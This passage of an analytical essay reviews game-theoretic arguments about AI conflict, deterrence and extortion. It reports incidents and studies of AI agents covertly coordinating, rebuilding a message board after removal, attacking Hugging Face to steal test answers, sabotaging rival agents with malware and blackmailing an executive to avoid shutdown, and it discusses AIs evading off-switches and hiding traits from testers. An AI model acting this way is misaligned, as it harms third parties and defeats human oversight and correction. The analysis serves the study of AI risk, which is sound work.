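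In Hendrycks's next table, a Leviathan imposes a penalty of 15 on anyone who attacks a pacifist and 200 on each side in a war. Each side's payoff from mutual peace is back to 5, so anyone comparing this table with the previous one would think the Leviathan had reduced that payoff by 100. Applied to Pinker's original numbers, the penalties make peace the best choice whatever the other side does, as Hendrycks intends. The penalty for war needs to be heavier because, if it were also 15, attacking would still be the better reply to an attack, and peace would make sense only if the other side were at least 78% likely to be peaceful. A single penalty for both cases would have to be above 50 to make peace the best choice without trust.

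Hendrycks suggests that people may be too weak to restrain AIs that seek dominance, and that some form of "AI Leviathan" could help keep those AIs in check. But he warns that its members might collude in secret, or that a few AIs at the top might take the power for themselves. He therefore wants its relationship with humanity to be "symbiotic and transparent".

Transparency may not be enough, because people might see an AI Leviathan misbehaving and still be unable to penalize it. Hendrycks proposes it for a situation in which people can't overpower advanced AIs. It would also have interests of its own. The table doesn't count the Leviathan as a player, and Pinker stresses that it works partly because it is a disinterested third party. He adds that a Leviathan that punishes people indiscriminately to stay in power can do as much harm as it prevents.

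### Would natural selection make AIs selfish?

Kin and group selection can shape AIs only if something like evolution acts on them. Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI systems differ from one another (variation), new systems resemble earlier ones because developers reuse designs and data (retention), and some systems spread more than others (differential fitness). He expects this to produce selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. An AI that people find hard to switch off because they have grown fond of it would be selfish in this sense.

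To describe how a trait changes over time, Hendrycks uses the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*ω*, *z*) + E<sub>*w*</sub>(Δ*z*)

Here *z* is how much of the trait an AI has, *z̄* is the average in the population, and *ω* is how often people copy the AI, relative to the average. The covariance measures whether AIs with more of the trait are copied more often. The last term is the average change in the trait between an AI and its successors, weighted by how often each AI is copied.

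Suppose that half of all AI agents deceive their users, and that people make an average of 1.1 copies of each deceptive agent and 0.9 of each honest one. Selection alone would raise the deceptive share from 50% to 55%. If developers then retrain a tenth of the deceptive copies to be honest, the share falls to 49.5%. So a selfish trait that selection favours may still not spread, depending on how strong the selection is and how well developers can detect and correct the trait.

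In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they compare its development to animal breeding. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people bred them to be. You can describe a cocker spaniel's genes as "selfishly" manipulating people with floppy ears, but that doesn't make the dog selfish. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks moves from this harmless sense of the word to the alarming one. They agree that AIs which "go feral", reproducing and competing without human control, could be a grave danger. Breeding doesn't guarantee safety either, since people also breed fighting dogs.

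Hendrycks had answered a version of this objection in the appendix to his 2023 paper. He argues that most commercial AI development is natural selection in practice, because developers select what keeps them competitive rather than what is safest. He adds that an AI which understands how people are testing it can hide its selfish traits. Boudry and Friederich respond that an AI with selfish motives to hide must already have them, so deception can't explain where the motives came from. That is a fair point about origins, but it doesn't answer Hendrycks's point about competition, because developers in a hurry can select for profit and get other traits along with it.

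*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they think some current techniques are gradually moving towards ecosystem scenarios. They also object that farmers bred animals for things like milk, while developers select AIs for intelligence, which erodes the advantage that keeps people in control. Boudry replies that chess programs far outplay humans without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can act only on the board, and AI agents are no longer confined in that way.

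### What AI agents have done

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested some of these ideas in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They entered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round, so that the models could not rely on memorised answers. Google's models exploited cooperative partners and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's were the most forgiving.

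The models also wrote nearly 32,000 explanations of their moves, which discussed how long the match might last and what the opponent was likely to do. This is the reasoning behind direct reciprocity, so the study is the best evidence for any of the five mechanisms among AIs. But models from different companies played the same games very differently, so an agent's training matters as well as its payoffs. The models tested are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

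Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had language models choose between products, academic papers and films from descriptions written by people or by language models. The models tended to choose the options described by a language model. This resembles the favouritism that Hendrycks fears kin selection could produce, but the models gave up nothing by choosing this way, and they may simply have preferred a style close to their own.

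Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recounts how Anthropic's Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in a business simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. A cartel is cooperation of the shopkeepers' kind and a natural case of direct reciprocity, since each member keeps prices high as long as the others do. Anthropic traced the behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. When it left this training out for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. This fits the comparison with breeding, since the developers had produced a trait by accident and could remove it once they noticed.

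In 2026 OpenAI took much longer to notice. From May, its agents in separate tests of hacking ability were leaving messages for one another and helping with one another's tasks, according to the Center for AI Safety. This seems to have begun when researchers failed to give one agent a file it needed and it tried to ask other agents for it. On 4 July the agents caused a service outage. OpenAI withdrew the privileges they had gained and removed their message board, though Anderson says it did not detect what the board was. Within days the agents had built another. They later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Some recognised in their written reasoning that this went beyond the test, but continued.

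Thousands of agents took part and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of three outside researchers who investigated the case at OpenAI's offices, told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. The conditions were unusual, because OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a milder incident in which agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's wrote 18,000 posts on a German message board during a web-retrieval task. The UK AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated across test runs.

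None of the five mechanisms clearly explains the OpenAI case. An agent gives up very little by sharing a discovery, so *c* is close to zero and every condition in the table is easy to meet. The agents also had similar tasks, so they may have helped one another because it was useful. Reciprocity would require them to withhold help from those who gave none, and there is no sign that they did. Imitation played some part, since one agent justified continuing the attack by noting that its peers were doing it.

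OpenAI's explanation comes closest to group selection. Anderson reports that the company partly blames training in which agents work as subordinates on a team, which may have taught them to defer to other agents. Training that rewards a team's results strengthens habits that help the team, including habits nobody wanted. People designed this process too, so it was still breeding in Boudry and Friederich's sense.

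Another experiment gives less support to kin selection, because the agents' conflicting goals mattered more than their similarity. Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same software and gave them incompatible tasks, such as translating it into different programming languages. If similarity were enough to make AIs cooperate, these agents should have found a compromise. Anderson reports that they instead tried to shut one another down, and that some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

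Developers can't simply train AI agents to cooperate more or to cooperate less. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond's 2025 report, divides the failures of multi-agent systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and reducing one can increase another. Anderson expects training for teamwork to make collusion more likely, while training agents to resist manipulation may make them hold to their goals so firmly that they also resist correction by people. He also cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept human correction even when each agent in it does. This supports Hendrycks's central claim that steering each agent is not the same as steering the system, and it doesn't assume that any agent is selfish.

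## Why would rational states or AI agents fight or threaten instead of settling?

Fighting uses up part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there is almost always a settlement that would leave both better off. Hendrycks therefore treats conflict as failed bargaining and asks why rational agents would fail to reach a deal. In his example, a customer trips in a shop and sues the owner. The customer has a 60% chance of winning $40,000, and a trial would cost each of them $10,000. On average, the customer would gain $14,000 from a trial (60% of $40,000, minus costs) and the owner would lose $34,000. Any payment between those two figures falls in the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

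More generally, suppose side A has a chance *p* of winning a prize worth *V*, and fighting costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. A will accept anything above *pV* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will give up anything below *pV* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range of settlements acceptable to both is as wide as the combined cost of fighting ($20,000 in the lawsuit), whatever the odds. Even when one side is weak and gets poor terms, both can do better by settling than by fighting. The political scientist James Fearon set out this puzzle in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), which Hendrycks cites for several of his causes of conflict.

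### How the range closes

Three of those causes follow one formula, although Hendrycks describes them separately. Each opens a gap between two figures for A's chance of winning, and the range disappears once the gap multiplied by *V* exceeds the combined costs. In the lawsuit, that takes a gap of more than 50 percentage points:

| Cause | The gap | A case that closes the range |
|---|---|---|
| Power shift | A's chance now, minus its chance later | 60% now, below 10% later |
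| First-strike advantage | A's chance if it strikes first, minus its chance if B does | 90% and 35% |
| Mistaken beliefs | A's estimate of its chance, minus B's estimate of it | 90% and 30% |

When the stakes are higher, a smaller gap between the two sides' estimates can eliminate the range. If the customer were suing for $400,000 at the same legal costs, a gap of just over five points would be enough. Reducing what each side loses by fighting has the same effect, which supports one of Hendrycks's worries about automated armies. Politicians who lose machines instead of soldiers face less public anger, so they lose less by going to war and the range narrows.

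A power shift creates a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because a party cannot credibly promise to keep it. Suppose the customer's chance of winning is about to fall below 10%. Even the owner's best offer would then be less than $14,000, so the customer does better to sue today. If the customer instead expects a later settlement in the middle of the range, a fall below 35% is enough to make suing now the better choice. A settlement signed today would solve the problem, because a court would hold the owner to it. States have no such court, so a rising state can reopen the deal once it is stronger.

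Hendrycks applies this to the United States and China. If China's spending on missiles and drones gave it a military advantage, the United States could no longer count on China to keep agreements about regulating AI. He compares this to "Thucydides' Trap", the idea that Sparta fought Athens because it feared Athens's rise, though he acknowledges that the history is much contested. The roles could be reversed if an American company came close to a decisive AI breakthrough. China would then be the declining side and would have reason to act early. Neither case makes war inevitable, since the shift in power has to be large compared with the losses from fighting, which would be enormous between nuclear powers.

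Hendrycks illustrates first-strike advantage with this table:

| | The other side defends | The other side attacks first |
|---|---|---|
| **You defend** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **You attack first** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side would attack even a rival it knew to be peaceful. His Pearl Harbor example describes a milder problem, in which two countries could not trust each other to hold back. If a successful surprise attack were worth 1.5 instead of 3, the game would be a stag hunt and reassurance could keep the peace.

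Hendrycks's remedy is to make defence stronger than attack, for instance by requiring advanced AIs to have an off-switch they can't tamper with. But an off-switch also lets people strike first, so an AI that wanted to keep running would have reason to get around the switch before anyone used it. The remedy therefore depends entirely on the switch being tamper-proof.

Some prizes can't be shared. Hendrycks imagines an AI training system that will eventually let whoever controls it dominate the world, but that would lose this power if its owners split up its computing hardware. In principle, the rivals could still avoid a fight by drawing lots. In the lawsuit, a draw that gave the customer a 60% chance of the $40,000 would be worth $24,000 to the customer and cost the owner the same, which is $10,000 better for each than a trial. But the loser of the draw for the AI system would have to accept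 domination. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in 2006 that indivisible prizes are for this reason really a commitment problem. Side payments have the same problem, since a dominant power could take them back.

When both sides are too optimistic about winning, there may be no settlement that both would accept. If the customer puts their own chance of winning at 90% and the owner puts it at 30%, the customer will refuse less than $26,000 and the owner will refuse to pay more than $22,000. Hendrycks suggests that Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 because it underestimated Ukraine's will to resist. Exchanging information may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and the other knows it. He thinks AI makes this problem worse because even developers struggle to predict how capable a new model will be.

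Hendrycks adds inequality as a cause of conflict outside bargaining theory. People compete over status even when they have plenty, and he thinks AIs may do so too. But his evidence is about human crime and gives little reason to expect envy in an AI.

The theory also assumes that each side acts as one rational agent. A leader who starts a war but suffers little from it may prefer fighting to any settlement that would suit the country. An AI may be less unified than a state, since its copies can have conflicting tasks, and a deal with one copy might not bind the rest. Hendrycks's other assumption, that nobody can enforce a contract, is much more realistic for states than for AI agents that work for companies under a functioning legal system.

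### Deterring a bid for dominance

The largest power shift that Hendrycks considers would come from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state would threaten to sabotage a rival's project to build it. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The threats escalate from covert sabotage through cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres and wider hostilities. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the think tank IAPS, includes energy infrastructure among the targets.

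Sabotage is tempting under the bargaining model. Suppose a rival's superintelligence would cut a state's chance of prevailing in a conflict from 40% to zero. The state has reason to fight now unless the combined losses from fighting would be at least 40% of what is at stake. A nuclear war could easily cause losses that large, but sabotage would cause far smaller ones. MAIM is meant to prevent the power shift itself, because no state has much reason to start a project that it expects rivals to sabotage before it is finished.

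That works only if rivals can see the project in time. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this line leaves almost no margin for error. Automation of research increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Foreign spies would also have to judge capabilities that the developers can't predict. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the red line is a nuclear attack and everyone knows when someone has crossed it.

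Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. They point out that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring nuclear retaliation, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But a secret research programme may not be obvious in the way a blackout is. Ambiguity is also a risk on Hendrycks's own account of conflict, since two sides that understand a red line differently have the kind of mistaken belief that closes the bargaining range. Hendrycks and Khoja propose to deal with this through continual talks, with small acts of sabotage as a warning if talks fail.

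Sabotage may also be too weak to deter. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved version, and MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the essay's war games, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped them. If winning the race is worth 100 to a state, and it loses 5 if it tries and fails, it gains on average by trying when its chance of success is above about 5%. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten much more than the project, and such threats carry a greater risk of war.

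*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their projects, and argue that doing so would be expensive and slow anyway. Large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They say the race to superintelligence creates the danger of escalation, which would exist even without MAIM. They give Russia as an example of a weak state that might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals.

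That reply is reasonable, because the declining side in a power shift is tempted to strike whether or not anyone has a policy about it. But it doesn't show that keeping projects vulnerable is safe. If two states are racing and each can disable the other's data centres, the one that strikes first may gain the lead, which is the first-strike advantage Chapter 7 warns about. The arrangement is stable only if the victim can still hit back. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence, but Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM depends on striking early, not on retaliation.

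There are few close historical parallels. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's, as well as the attacks on Iran. None was a standoff between equals. Germany was already at war with the Allies, and North Korea got the bomb despite the cyberattacks. According to the paper, stability would require each side to have enough visibility into the other and enough ability to sabotage it.

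The two camps are closer on what to do next. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at things outsiders can monitor, such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier red lines may be necessary, and see sabotage as a stopgap until states can inspect one another's data centres. They expect the threat of sabotage to make states agree to inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

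### Extortion

MAIM uses a threat to stop a rival from becoming dominant. Extortion uses one to make another agent give up something it would otherwise keep. Hendrycks begins with a result from the repeated prisoner's dilemma that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson published in 2012. They found strategies that guarantee a player a larger share of the gains from cooperation than its partner gets. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin described one of these, Extort-2, the same year. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, it cooperates with these probabilities:

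| What happened in the last round | Chance that Extort-2 cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 8/9 |
| Extort-2 cooperated, its partner defected | 1/2 |
| Extort-2 defected, its partner cooperated | 1/3 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against a partner who always cooperates, Extort-2 ends up cooperating in three quarters of the rounds. It averages 3.5 points a round and the partner averages 2.25. Mutual defection gives each player 1 point, so Extort-2 gains 2.5 points above that level and the partner gains half as much, 1.25. Always cooperating is still the partner's best response if Extort-2 will never change its strategy. Defecting every time would soon leave both players with only 1 point a round.

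Two extortionists end up defecting against each other, because each insists on twice the other's gain, which is possible only if both gain nothing. Hendrycks concludes that extortionists can persist while they are rare, and that one extortionist can do very well in a small group of cooperators. He calls this "extremely worrying", because a few powerful AIs might form such a group, but concedes that the models rest on fragile assumptions.

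One of those assumptions is that only the victim adapts. Tit-for-tat keeps the two players' scores almost equal in the long run, and against Extort-2 the scores can be equal only at 1 point each. Compared with giving in, the tit-for-tat player loses 1.25 points a round and the extortionist loses 2.5, so an extortionist that could learn would have reason to back down. Whether extortion works therefore depends on who can commit first, and the game doesn't give the more intelligent player an advantage in doing so.

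Hendrycks cites ransomware and hostage-taking as real cases of extortion that often work even when the victims understand exactly what is happening. He expects AIs to be both skilled extortionists and easy victims. People react little to the difference between a large harm and a vast one, which limits what an extortionist gains by threatening more. An AI that weighed harm strictly by its size would lack this protection. If it had to give up 1 million to prevent a threat that it thought had a 0.1% chance of being real, it should give in whenever the threatened harm exceeded 1 billion, and the extortionist may need no extra resources to make a bigger threat. An impartial AI would also care about harm to strangers, so an extortionist could use anyone as a hostage.

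In Hendrycks's most extreme case, an AI simulates huge numbers of conscious digital minds and threatens to torture them. He says AI extortion may be unlikely but could have an immense impact.

A victim that also considers future threats has more reason to refuse, because extortionists gain nothing by threatening an AI known never to give in. Hendrycks recognises that an AI that cares about the distant future might refuse for this reason. He worries that this would lead to more threats being carried out, since extortionists have to follow through on some to remain credible. This is most likely while each side is still learning how the other behaves. An impartial AI with a firm and well-known policy of refusal might be harder to extort than a person.

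Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gives some evidence that AI models will use extortion against people. Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In one test, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown, so the figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use. In a variant of the test, the same model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those where it said it was being tested.

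### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident.

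At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

Some of the behaviour fits the bargaining model. GPT-5.2 lost all its games without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, because it became far more aggressive as time ran out. A deadline works like a power shift, since a side that is behind will soon have nothing left to bargain with. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne also found models arguing that they should act before the balance changed. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the rising power had read in the scenario that its opportunity might not come again.

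The games also left little room for a settlement. Each ended with a winner, decided either by knockout or by the final balance between the two sides, so the players were in effect competing for an indivisible prize. A model that refused to make concessions may just have been trying to win. The accidents are more troubling for anyone who wants to automate retaliation. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war because the simulation escalated a less extreme choice it had made. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

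Models seem much more restrained when they give advice on a single decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

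The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. For three models, nuclear options became more common when the researchers added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. These results support Hendrycks's point that unreliable military AI makes a rival's intentions harder to read. A government that relied on such advice might not be able to predict its own behaviour in a crisis or explain it to an opponent.

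### Could rights for AIs make bargains hold?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to people and AIs in "Will AI and Humanity Go to War?". He expects both of the model's main obstacles to a settlement to be severe. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so each side could easily misjudge its chances, and a sudden improvement could shift power faster than any agreement could adjust. His remedies include measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how much they improve.

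Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib also propose a way to make bargains hold. "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024) argues that people and AIs with conflicting goals are in a prisoner's dilemma as long as AIs have no legal rights. People can switch an AI off or take whatever it produces, so no promise to an AI is binding, and each side does better to attack first. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. The two sides could then trade, and many future exchanges would be worth more to each side than anything it could gain from a fight. The argument doesn't require AIs to be conscious, because its purpose is to protect people.

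The proposal fills a gap in Hendrycks's account, which assumes that nobody can enforce a bargain. Courts can enforce one while AIs are weaker than the states that back the courts, and an AI with property has something to lose if the legal order collapses. But AIs that grew rich through trade could become strong enough to ignore the courts, and people who foresaw this would have the same reason to act early as a declining power. Even if rights made each exchange safe, the shift in power could remain a problem unless AIs kept needing what people have to offer.
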